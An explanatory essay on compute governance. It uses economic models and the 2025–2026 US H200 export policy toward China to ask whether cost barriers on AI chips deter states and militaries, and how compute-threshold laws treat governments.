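# Do cost barriers on AI computing power stop states and militaries?

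## How do rules on computing power raise its cost?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Governments have begun to regulate compute as a way to steer AI, a practice known as compute governance. The United States restricts which AI chips its companies may sell to China, the European Union puts extra obligations on developers whose models took a very large amount of compute to train, and some researchers have proposed capping the size of training runs. Nearly all of these rules make compute more expensive for someone. The extra cost matters a good deal to a university or a start-up, but it is much less obvious whether it matters to a government or an army, which may pay almost any price. The answer depends on how each rule raises the cost.

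Engineers count compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. They write large totals as powers of ten, so 10²⁶ FLOP is a one followed by 26 zeros. AI chips are processors that perform a huge number of these operations at the same time. The H200, a chip from the American company Nvidia, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, so a single H200 would need about 3,200 years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A cluster is a large number of chips with fast links between them, so that they can all work on one model. A cluster of 10,000 H200s would need a little under four months if the chips ran at full speed throughout, which real clusters never quite do.

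Developers go to this trouble because more compute has reliably given them better models. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, the compute behind leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years, doubling about every six months. Those figures run to early 2024, and spending has kept climbing since. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), five large technology companies made capital investments of more than $400 billion in 2025, and the International Energy Agency expected that sum to rise by 75% in 2026. Supply has struggled to keep up because only a few companies can make the chips, and the special memory that goes into them is also scarce.

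Computing power appeals to regulators because they can control it. Heim and colleagues argue that large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power. Chips are also excludable, meaning a government can supply or withhold them, which it can hardly do with data or algorithms. They are quantifiable, because anyone with the specifications can work out how many operations a chip performs per second. The supply chain is concentrated, with several steps each dominated by one company. Heim and colleagues call it highly inelastic, meaning that extra money buys few extra chips in the short run.

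In 2024 the same group wrote that nobody could inconspicuously acquire or use the tens of thousands of chips behind an advanced model. That now seems only partly right. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Tim Scott opening a December 2026 hearing on American chip controls by listing how buyers had reportedly got round them, through smuggling, intermediaries in third countries, and renting chips remotely in places like Singapore and Malaysia. A finished cluster may well be hard to hide, but chips are evidently easier to hide on their way to one. Algorithms also improve, so any given ability requires less compute over time, and a specialised model can be powerful without much of it. Heim and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training took less than 10²³ FLOP,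 about a hundredth of what went into models like GPT-4.

### Four kinds of rule

An export control forbids a sale abroad or requires the seller to get a licence for it. This raises the price of chips by reducing how many can lawfully reach the country in question. Buyers who want more chips than the licences allow bid against one another. Some turn to smugglers, who charge for the risk. Others buy weaker chips, and then need more of them, and more electricity, for the same work. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) describes the American controls as aiming to keep Chinese developers from assembling the clusters of tens of thousands of chips that go into a frontier model, one at or near the most capable of its time. The controls were never meant to set a particular price. A rich buyer can therefore outbid a poor one for the chips that get through, but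 higher bids do little to increase the supply, except by drawing in more smuggling.

**Charges on sales.** A tariff, fee or revenue share raises the price of each chip without limiting how many a buyer can purchase. Sales fall only if some buyers decide the chips are no longer worth the price. If a buyer purchases just as many at the higher price, the charge only raises money.

**Threshold rules** impose legal duties on developers whose training runs exceed a set amount of compute. An American executive order of October 2023, since revoked, made developers report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, more than anyone had used at the time. The EU's AI Act set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, which three or four models had exceeded by early 2024. Developers have to pay for staff, tests, documents and lawyers, and these costs grow much more slowly than the cost of the run itself. A developer just over the threshold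 has to produce much the same paperwork as one ten times over it, so compliance takes up the smallest share of the budget in the largest projects.

A cap forbids training runs above a certain size, either for everyone or for everyone without special permission. No one can lawfully buy compute for a forbidden run at any price. The remaining costs are those of breaking the law, by hiding the run or disguising it as several smaller ones, or of staying within it by finding better algorithms. Caps are still mostly proposals. Heim and colleagues discuss a related idea, which they call speculative, in which several parties would each hold part of a cryptographic key and a risky training run could start only if enough of them agreed.

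Of the four, only charges are designed to work by raising the price. The others raise costs as a side effect, and some government policies push costs down. The United States and the EU have each put about $50 billion into subsidies for chip-making, according to Heim and colleagues.

Even the charges had little to do with deterrence. The main one so far is the 25% that Washington takes on sales of the H200 to China. President Trump, quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, explained the policy in terms of American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, gave another reason in a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that issues the licences. He expected controlled sales to strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Both aims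 depend on the sales going ahead, as does the government's revenue from the charge.

American controls on AI chips for China began in October 2022, when the Biden administration required licences for the most powerful ones. It tightened the rules in October 2023. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts how the Trump administration halted exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the limits, in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later. In August 2025 Trump said that Nvidia would hand over 15% of its H20 revenue from China. The H200 announcement came on 8 December 2025, and the licensing rule for that chip followed on 15 January 2026. A rule on remote access to chips followed in November 2026.

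### The 25% charge on the H200

The H200 is a step below Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which stayed off limits, but allowing Chinese firms to buy it was still a large concession. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best chip those firms could lawfully buy.

The US administration collects its charge on chips sold to China as an import duty, probably because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The chips are made in Taiwan and would not ordinarily pass through the United States. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires exporters to have an independent American laboratory test samples from every shipment inside the United States, so chips bound for China have to enter the country first. A presidential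 proclamation of 14 January imposes a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips that importers do not intend for use in the United States (White & Case, *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*). Importers can often reclaim duty on goods that they re-export, but the proclamation does not allow this (EY, 2026).

The charge probably adds no more than a third to the price, unless Nvidia uses it as an excuse for a bigger rise. If Nvidia wants to keep $100 from each unit, a 25% duty on that value brings the buyer's bill to $125. If the government instead takes 25% of the proceeds, as ABC News describes the December announcement, Nvidia has to charge $133 to keep $100. If Nvidia accepts a thinner margin, the buyer pays a smaller increase or none. Scarcity has a much larger effect. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters article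 published by AsiaOne, reports that the unofficial price of an H200 server in mainland China roughly tripled in the year to October 2026.

The licensing rule also sets limits that buyers cannot avoid by paying more. Before January, the Bureau presumed that it would refuse applications to export such chips to China. It now considers them case by case if the chip stays under set ceilings for processing speed and memory bandwidth. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American customers' orders or divert factory capacity from them. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers for use in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers, and sales for military use remain banned. Tang and Tran report that some researchers interpreted these conditions as allowing just under a million H200s, more than twice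 the number of comparable chips that China's own factories were likely to produce that year.

Far fewer chips reached China. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, puts the American limit at 100,000 chips per company, which across ten companies comes close to the researchers' million. Yet AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that in mid-July, six months after the rule took effect, Kessler told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of the chip to China. American officials were not delaying the sales, at least not by the autumn. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, published in November and based on three unnamed sources, reports that Kessler pressed staff to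 approve the sales faster.

Most of the delay came from China's government, which wants its companies to rely less on American technology and can grant or withhold its own import approvals. Early in the year, it was reportedly going to let some firms import foreign chips only if they also bought Chinese ones, in a ratio that Tang and Tran give as 70:30. According to a July report, Chinese officials might allow fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, for training models, and wanted firms to run those models on Chinese processors where possible. The first deliveries under Chinese import licences, to ByteDance and Tencent, became public in August. Even then, James notes, most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By early November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, and around 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter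 the mainland.

The figure of 600,000 chips comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). For 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Either most of the stock had not yet entered Nvidia's books as sales to China, or it arrived by some other route, or the count is too high. Even a much smaller stock would point to the same bottleneck, because three people told Reuters that Beijing had yet to approve imports in large volumes.

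The US government's 25% share of the price does not appear to have held sales back, since Chinese companies were ordering heavily. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card, the RTX Pro 5500, at a total list price of over $35 billion. H200 sales were limited by Washington's export licences and Beijing's import licences, whichever allowed fewer chips. Beijing may have held back partly because it disliked giving the American government a quarter of the price, though the reporting attributes its reluctance to concern about dependence on US technology.

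The episode provides less evidence about armies. The rule allowed sales to commercial firms but barred military users at any price, so the episode does not show what a defence ministry would have paid. It does show a government turning down computing power that its own companies were eager to buy, which would be surprising if states simply wanted as many chips as they could afford.

Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Even if Nvidia resumes shipping, the United States may block the sales. At the hearing on 3 December, Scott, the Republican chairman, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior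 Democrat, accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of risking national security for profit.

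## What does it mean for a buyer to ignore price?

People who doubt that cost barriers work often say that a government will pay any price for computing power. No buyer literally does, since everyone runs out of money eventually. But a buyer can come close over the range of prices that a rule is likely to produce, and economists have a way to measure how close. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity that someone buys, divided by the percentage change in the price:

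elasticity = % change in quantity ÷ % change in price

Elasticity is normally negative, because people buy less of a thing when its price rises. If a 10% rise in price cuts purchases by 2%, the elasticity is −0.2. Economists call demand inelastic when elasticity is between 0 and −1, and elastic when it is beyond −1. The dividing line is −1 because there a price rise leaves total spending unchanged, as the buyer takes fewer chips but pays more for each. When demand is inelastic, a price rise increases total spending. A buyer who ignored price completely would have an elasticity of zero. eCampusOntario, a publisher of open textbooks, lists life-saving drugs among the goods that come close to this.

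When a price changes a lot, the calculated elasticity depends on which price is the starting point. A buyer who always spends $300 million gets 10,000 chips at $30,000 each and 3,333 at $90,000. The rise to $90,000 is a 200% increase and cuts purchases by 67%, so the elasticity is −0.33. If the price then returns to $30,000, it falls by 67% and purchases rise by 200%, which gives −3. OpenStax's *Price Elasticity of Demand and Price Elasticity of Supply* avoids this problem by dividing each change by the average of the two values, which gives −1 in both directions. Anyone calculating elasticity from a news report that chip prices tripled is likely to get −0.33, which makes a fixed budget look like indifference to price.

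### Three buyers and a price that triples

Suppose a seller of AI chips raises the price from $30,000 to $90,000 and can fill every order. Three buyers each bought 10,000 chips at the old price. A ministry has an elasticity of −0.2 at every price, so its purchases fall to 3^−0.2, or about 80%, of their old level. A university has a fixed grant of $300 million. An army is building a machine that needs exactly 10,000 chips. It has no use for fewer, and it will pay up to $300,000 for each.

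| Buyer | Chips at $30,000 | Chips at $90,000 | Spending at $30,000 | Spending at $90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry (elasticity −0.2) | 10,000 | 8,027 | $300 million | $722 million |
| University (fixed budget, elasticity −1) | 10,000 | 3,333 | $300 million | $300 million |
| Army (10,000 or none) | 10,000 | 10,000 | $300 million | $900 million |

At the higher price, the university buys two thirds fewer chips. The ministry buys a fifth fewer and spends 2.4 times as much, and the army buys as many as before. If the higher price was meant to keep chips away from governments, it has mostly failed, since the university has cut its purchases by the largest share.

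The ministry and the army both seem to ignore price, but they would behave very differently if it kept rising. The ministry would keep trimming its order. At $3 million a chip it would still want nearly 4,000 chips and spend about $12 billion, which is a good reason to treat a constant elasticity as an approximation that holds only over some range. The army would buy all 10,000 chips at $299,000 each and none at $301,000. Seeing it pay $90,000 would not reveal the price at which it stops buying. Real armed forces probably fall somewhere between the two, since they have cut weapons orders when prices rose.

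### When there are only so many chips

Suppose instead that the seller has only 21,360 chips. At $30,000 each, the three buyers want 30,000 chips in total, so they bid up the price until their total demand falls to 21,360. That happens at $90,000, where the ministry wants 8,027 chips, the university 3,333 and the army 10,000. Each buyer gets the same number of chips and pays the same total as in the table, but this time the shortage has set the price.

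If the army then decides that it needs 14,000 chips, the price has to rise to about $293,000 per chip before the other buyers give up the 4,000 it still lacks. The army pays $4.1 billion for its full order, leaving the university with about 1,020 chips and the ministry with about 6,340. The army's willingness to pay has won it a bigger share and made every chip more expensive, but the total supply is still 21,360. The army could not have bought 25,000 chips at any price.

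In a supply-limited market, more money brings few or no extra goods in the period considered. Over a few weeks there may be no more chips to buy, while over several years high prices can pay for new factories or a better smuggling route. A limit of 21,360 chips won't stop an army that needs 10,000 and can outbid everyone else. To stop it, a government has to set the total below the army's own needs or control who receives the chips.

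In such a market, a charge on sales takes money from the seller without changing what buyers pay or how many chips they get. Suppose the seller's government adds a 25% charge while the number of chips stays at 21,360. Buyers want the chips as much as before, so they still bid the price up to $90,000, and the seller keeps $72,000 of it.

The price premium, the percentage buyers pay above a benchmark price, therefore results from the limit, but it is a poor measure of how tight the limit is. In the example the premium is 200%. If all three buyers had been universities with fixed grants, the same 21,360 chips would have sold for about $42,000 each, a premium of 40%. A high premium is good evidence that some limit binds and that some buyers keep buying despite high prices, but it doesn't show how many chips got through, which is what a government trying to restrict them mostly wants to know.

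Past prices and purchases alone don't reveal a buyer's price elasticity. If the price of a chip triples and a buyer takes 10,000 both before and after, the buyer may be an army that does not care about price or a university whose grant has tripled. *Instrumental Variables and the Search for Identification* describes how economists ran into this problem when estimating demand for goods such as herring and butter. When supply and demand both move, each observed price and quantity is a point where the two curves crossed at the time, and a line through those points is neither curve. To estimate demand, economists need something that moved supply but not demand, as a storm might by reducing the herring catch.

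The supply of AI chips has rarely changed while demand held steady. Governments tightened and loosened their controls during an AI boom, when buyers wanted more chips every month anyway. So the threefold rise in H200 server prices that Reuters reported in mainland China is compatible with almost any elasticity of demand.

### Naming a price or naming a quantity

Economists have long argued about whether a regulator should control price or quantity. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman imagined a planner who wants a certain amount of a good and can either order that amount or set a price and let producers respond. If the planner knows everything, both methods give the same result, because for every quantity there is a price that leads producers to make it. But if the planner is unsure what the good costs to make, an order fixes the quantity and leaves the cost uncertain, while a price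 fixes the cost of the last unit and leaves the quantity uncertain.

Weitzman worked out which mistake is worse. The advantage of prices over quantities is approximately

Δ = σ² (B″ + C″) ÷ 2C″²

where σ² measures how wrong the planner may be about the cost of an extra unit, C″ is how fast that cost rises as output grows, and B″, a negative number, is how fast the benefit of an extra unit falls. The sign of Δ depends only on B″ + C″. The planner should name a quantity if benefits curve more sharply than costs, and otherwise a price.

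One of Weitzman's examples of a sharp curve is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price per flight would be foolish, because too few planes would mean disaster and extra ones would be useless. Military strength can be another example, if a certain level of defence just neutralises an opponent's attack. A third is ball bearings, which Western governments have since tried to keep from Russia. A factory short of one type of bearing loses far more than the value of the bearings, because everything they were meant to go into stands idle.

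Weitzman noted that the same reasoning applies to dividing a scarce good among users, with their benefits replacing the producers' costs. A government that restricts chip exports is like his planner, because it does not know how much chips are worth to foreign buyers. It should limit the number of chips if the danger jumps once a buyer has enough for a particular system, but a price works as well or better if each chip adds about the same danger.

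A price is a risky way to restrain some states, as the army in the example shows. Weitzman warned that when the cost of an extra unit is nearly constant, even a tiny error in the price leads to far too much or far too little output. The army values every chip at $300,000, so it would go from buying freely to buying nothing as the price rose slightly past that point. A regulator would have to guess this limit, which the army has a strong reason to hide.

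Weitzman suggested in a footnote that when the total supply is known, the best method is to hand out ration tickets and let people resell them. That makes sense for petrol, where nobody minds much who ends up with it, but it is a bad idea for chips because the army would buy up the tickets. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, a later extension of the model, finds that fixed quotas can beat tradable ones when the regulated goods are imperfect substitutes. H200s are physically identical, but to the American government one in a Chinese drug discovery laboratory is a poor substitute for one in a Chinese missile institute. That is presumably why its January 2026 rule combined a ceiling on total shipments with a ban on military use.

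### Smugglers and buyers who keep paying

Weitzman assumes that everyone obeys the planner. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, asked what happens when a government bans a good and has to catch the people who sell it. Their main case is illegal drugs. They assume that many traffickers compete and that all have the same cost per unit, so the price equals that cost. Policing raises the cost because traffickers spend money on hiding, lose some of their shipments, and face punishment if caught. The price of the shipments that arrive has to cover all of this.

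A smuggler buys chips at $30,000 each and spends $3,000 concealing each one. Customs catches one shipment in five, and the smuggler then loses the goods and pays a fine of $20,000 per chip. The formula gives a break-even price of $46,250 per chip. At that price the ministry buys about 9,170 chips, and its bill rises from $300 million to $424 million. The chips themselves account for $275 million of that, and the rest covers concealment, seized goods and fines.

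When enforcement raises costs by a small percentage, spending on the good changes by that percentage multiplied by (1 + elasticity). Becker and colleagues put the elasticity of demand for drugs at about −0.5, though they admit that nobody has reliable estimates. If so, enforcement that raises the price by 10% cuts consumption by about 5% and raises spending by about 5%. Competing traffickers make no profit on average, so the extra spending goes on more labour, transport and bribery.

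The same arithmetic applies to chips wherever smugglers can get more of them by paying more. In those cases, harsher punishment also makes the smugglers who aren't caught richer, because the price has to cover the losses of those who are. Becker and colleagues think such profits help explain why traffickers can afford to corrupt officials.

Becker and colleagues' model assumes that traffickers can always obtain more of a drug at the same cost, which fits AI chips poorly. When the United States banned alcohol, underground suppliers replaced the legal brewers, but no underground supplier can make an H200. Chip smugglers have to divert goods that a handful of companies produce, so closing a route may remove chips from the market as well as make them more expensive. Becker and colleagues do consider sellers with limited supply. In that case, a given increase in sellers' costs changes price and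 quantity less, and some of what buyers pay is profit for the sellers with the lowest costs. A large premium on a smuggled chip therefore need not mean that smuggling it was expensive.

They also argue that taxing a legal drug can reduce its use by more than banning it. If the tax keeps the legal price just below the smugglers' price, hardly anyone bothers to smuggle. In the chip example, that allows a tax of up to $16,250, about twice what a 25% charge on a $30,000 chip would raise. This is a good argument about the cost of enforcement, but the tax would do little to stop a determined state, because the ministry would still buy nine tenths of its chips and the army all of them.

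The largest difference is whose losses count. Leaving aside the cost of policing, Becker and colleagues calculate that with an elasticity of −0.5, a ban is worthwhile only if the harm to others is more than twice what the drug is worth to its users. For a buyer like the ministry, the same formula requires the harm to be more than five times that value. These thresholds are so high because the calculation treats the money that users and traffickers waste as a loss to society. A government trying to hold back a rival's army would be unlikely to count the rival's wasted money as a loss, and might well consider it a benefit.

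### Four aims

It is often unclear which benefit a government is after. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) complains that economic measures such as sanctions tend to have ambiguous objectives and poorly defined criteria for success. A barrier that makes compute expensive could have any of four aims: to deny the buyer chips, delay their arrival, drain money the buyer would have spent elsewhere, or expose the purchase to outsiders. Whether a buyer who ignores price defeats the barrier depends on its aim.

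A higher price alone won't keep chips from a buyer whose demand is inelastic. When the price triples, the ministry buys 80% as many chips as before, and the army buys just as many. A government can still deny chips to such a buyer by limiting how many are available, or by refusing to sell to it and enforcing that refusal.

Delay depends on how fast chips arrive. If the only barrier is a higher price, a rich state is delayed no longer than it takes to approve a bigger budget. If only 2,000 chips a month get into a country, the army needs at least five months to collect 10,000, even if it buys every one, unless it finds another route. The army can still outbid other buyers, so the university may wait years.

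It is harder to judge whether the risk of exposure deters a buyer that ignores price. Threshold rules and licences make buyers identify themselves, and a state that does not mind the cost of the paperwork may mind very much that a foreign government reads it. But such a state can also pay for secrecy. In the model of Becker and colleagues, traffickers spend more on avoiding detection as punishments get heavier, and a buyer that ignores price will pay for this. However, bigger payments pass through more hands and so leave more traces. Whether the extra spending makes detection more or less likely probably depends more on the route and the investigators than on elasticity.

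Raising the price for an inelastic buyer serves only one aim, which is to drain the buyer's budget. Schelling (1967), in *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs*, applied the idea of elasticity to a rival with a fixed military budget. If the price of something the rival insists on having goes up, the rival spends more on it and has less for everything else. If the army in the example has $10 billion for all purposes, it has $9.7 billion left after buying its machine when chips cost $30,000 each, $9.1 billion when they cost $90,000, and $7 billion when they cost $300,000.

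At $301,000 the army gives up the machine and keeps its whole $10 billion. Schelling warned that a price high enough to make a rival do without diverts none of the rival's money. A government therefore cannot fully deny a buyer computing power through price and also drain its budget, because a buyer who gives up stops paying. The university spends the same $300 million at any price, so a higher price leaves it with fewer chips but takes no more of its money.

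Schelling's clearest historical case is the bombing of Germany in the Second World War. The economist Burton Klein found that, at the height of the bombing, up to a third of German military production went into defence against air attack. To the extent that Germany was protecting its people and cities, those resources were unavailable for fighting at the front.

During the Cold War, American strategists turned this into a peacetime method called cost-imposing strategy, in which one side makes military choices that lead the other to spend even more in response. *Winning the Peace Through Cost Imposition* (Ekman, 2014) traces its place in American planning to a 1972 paper by Andrew Marshall, which described the contest with the Soviet Union as a long competition and led officials to look for areas where the United States had a lasting advantage. In the standard example, the Soviet Union built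 over 10,000 surface-to-air missile systems to guard a 12,000-mile border because American bombers might penetrate its airspace. One estimate puts its spending on those missiles alone at $120 billion.

Ekman doubts that this was a clear win. By Ekman's count, the United States spent about $128 billion, in 1987 dollars, buying the bombers and their refuelling tankers. That figure leaves out crews, bases and upgrades, while the Soviet figure leaves out radars and interceptor aircraft, so the two aren't properly comparable. The Soviet air defence command was also powerful enough that it might have received the money anyway. Frank Carlucci, who inherited the programme as defence secretary, denied that its purpose was to bankrupt the Soviet Union.

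The idea is still in use. Air University's *Cost Imposition in Strategic Competition and PRC Views of U.S. Systems* lists work by American officers, some of it from 2026, on making China spend more to counter American ships and satellites. *A Framework for Examining Long-Term Strategic Competition Between Major Powers* (Mahnken, 2017) separates cost imposition from denial, defined there as convincing a rival that it cannot achieve its aims by force. Mahnken holds that a good cost-imposing strategy is cheap for the side that starts it and expensive for the other. It may work by persuading the rival to drop a project or by steering it into waste, and these again require opposite kinds of buyer.

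A cost barrier on chips costs the government that imposes it little, though its companies lose sales, and the buyer pays a premium on every chip. That makes the barrier look attractive by Mahnken's test, but the buyer's country loses less than the buyer pays. If a Chinese ministry pays three times the normal price to a Chinese middleman, most of the extra money stays in China, and the state can tax some of it back. The ministry's budget shrinks, as Schelling's argument requires, but the country loses only what goes abroad or gets used up in smuggling. Schelling also saw that a rival government can pass the cost on to its civilians and leave its army's budget intact.

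## What do compute-threshold proposals assume about who can pay?

Threshold rules and caps rely on compute already being expensive rather than trying to make it so. A large training run costs more than most developers can raise. How much a rich government can undermine these rules depends on their purpose. Some thresholds only decide which developers must file reports and test their models. If an army trains a large model outside such a rule, regulators can still supervise the other developers. Other proposals aim to prevent certain models from being built, or to restrict them to a few trusted organizations, and a single determined buyer may be enough to defeat that aim.

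### How lawmakers have used money

Every compute threshold that lawmakers have enacted so far only determines whom to regulate, and the earliest ones did not take cost into account. As *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) explains, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is capable enough to pose a "systemic risk". Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, keep track of serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. The European Commission can change the threshold and can also designate a model on other grounds. The US executive order of October 2023, which was in force until January 2025, also counted operations regardless of their cost.

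In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, whose text appears in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The bill would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and the compute cost more than $100 million. Developers would have calculated this cost from average cloud computing prices at the start of training, so a company that owned its chips could not have avoided coverage by reporting lower costs.

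A $100 million cost test like this covers fewer models as compute gets cheaper. An H200 at full speed would need about 28 million hours for 10²⁶ FLOP, or $100 million at a rent of $3.60 an hour. Real clusters are slower, and at half speed the run takes twice as many hours, so it reaches $100 million at $1.80 an hour. If rents had fallen below that, a developer could have trained a 10²⁶ FLOP model without coming under the bill, though the model would have been no safer. The test suits lawmakers who want to spare firms with small budgets, but it makes less sense if they are worried about what the model can do.

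Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, partly because of its thresholds. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the most expensive ones, or more so, and that a law covering only the expensive ones could therefore give the public "a false sense of security".

A year later Newsom signed a milder law with the same compute threshold and no test of what a model cost. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework if they train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Developers above the compute threshold but with less revenue have lighter duties. They must publish a basic report on each model they release, report serious incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic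 risk. The statute's criteria are training compute and company revenue, although an analysis for the California State Assembly describes the target as developers of "the most powerful and expensive models".

New York made the same change. The original RAISE Act counted a developer as large once it had spent over $5 million on one frontier model and over $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaced this with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and California's revenue test. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

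A revenue test is a sensible way to identify companies that can easily bear the cost of compliance, but it makes less sense for other developers. A defence ministry with a $50 billion budget and no sales would presumably count as small, if the law covered ministries at all.

None of these lawmakers seems to have wanted high prices to keep people out of AI. Both Californian bills included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and SB 1047 began by stating that researchers and start-ups should have access to compute. California's legislature would probably not have planned to subsidise compute if it had been relying on high prices as a safeguard.

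### Why regulators count compute

People who favour thresholds mostly accept that compute is a crude measure of danger, but they argue that regulators need some measure before a model exists. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that developers often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it. By then a dangerous model may already have done harm, or someone may have stolen it. Developers do know roughly how much compute they will use before they start. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made a similar case earlier in 2024, proposing that regulators use training compute as a first filter and then look more closely at models above the threshold.

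Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the most direct defence of cost thresholds in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They distinguish rules that limit what developers may do with their systems from rules about how developers work, such as a duty to register a large model. A ban on some use of AI needs careful weighing of its benefits and drawbacks, but a duty to register needs much less, because at worst a company does unnecessary paperwork. They think compute and cost may be the only workable stand-ins for risk until governments have agencies that can evaluate AI systems well.

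This argument is persuasive, but it deals with only one kind of error, where the threshold catches a harmless company. States raise the opposite problem, where the threshold misses a dangerous developer, and that error may do much more harm than some wasted paperwork.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". They advise lawmakers to be ready to update the number, and to replace the measure if it stops working. SB 53 puts some of this into practice by requiring a state department to recommend, by the start of 2027 and every year after, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer.

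Belfield relies on expense more openly than most. Belfield argues that frontier AI depends on "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure", so governments can concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies. On this view, no university, open-source group or start-up could raise the money, and if the trend in costs continued, frontier training would be "out of reach to all but the richest companies and states".

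The case for thresholds assumes that developers are few because training is expensive. It also assumes that they are companies subject to the regulator's law, that outsiders can detect a large training run, and that the expensive models are the dangerous ones. These assumptions are fair for a handful of American technology companies, at least for now, but less so for a state.

### Few developers, because training is expensive

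A fixed amount of compute gets cheaper as chips improve, and developers' budgets grow, so more models pass a fixed threshold every year. Three or four models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by early 2024. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about twenty at the end of that year. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) put the number at about thirty in April 2025 and forecast the total for the end of 2028.

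| Training compute | Released models, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

To get these figures, Kumar and Manning projected the compute that the whole AI industry would use, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assumed 40% of it would go into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. They then divided this training compute among large and small models in the proportions developers used from 2017 to 2023. The database behind those proportions includes only notable models, so the forecasts may be somewhat low. The number of models under any one law will be smaller, because neither the EU nor the United States would regulate a model that a Chinese company trained and released only in China.

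These are counts of models, and one company can release several. Still, 81 models is far more than the two that existed when the forecast came out. Belfield expected regulators to raise their thresholds over time to keep the group small. Kumar and Manning tested a version of this, a threshold that is always a tenth of the largest training run so far. It would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models each year through 2028. This kind of threshold is useful for finding the leading companies. But a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP can do as much harm in 2028 as in 2025, unless defences have improved, and a rising threshold would eventually leave it unsupervised.

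If five or six governments trained their own frontier models, regulators would have perhaps fifteen developers to watch. That number is manageable, but the governments would be the developers least likely to cooperate. High prices also drive out some developers more than others. When the price of chips tripled in the earlier example, the university bought two thirds fewer, while the army bought as many as before. If compute stayed expensive enough to keep the number of developers small, governments and the companies they fund would probably make up a growing share of them.

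Kumar and Manning's forecasts would not include a model that an army trains for its own use, because their figures cover only models that developers release.

### Companies under the regulator's law

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers private contractors as well as ministries. The word "exclusively" keeps it fairly narrow, so a company that sells a general-purpose model to the public still has the duties that apply above 10²⁵ FLOP, even if an army also uses the model. Those duties probably don't apply to a defence ministry that trains a model and keeps it for itself, because they fall on developers who put a model on the European market.

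The American states reach a similar result through definitions. New York's law applies to a "person" who trains a frontier model, and defines a person as an individual, company or other nongovernmental group. California's SB 1047 had the same definition. The laws of both states also exclude the federal government's lawful activity from "catastrophic risk", the harm that developers must assess. California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A company might therefore have fewer duties when it trains a model for the Pentagon than when it trains a commercial one.

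New York's law also exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium that the state helps to fund, and academic research at the state's universities.

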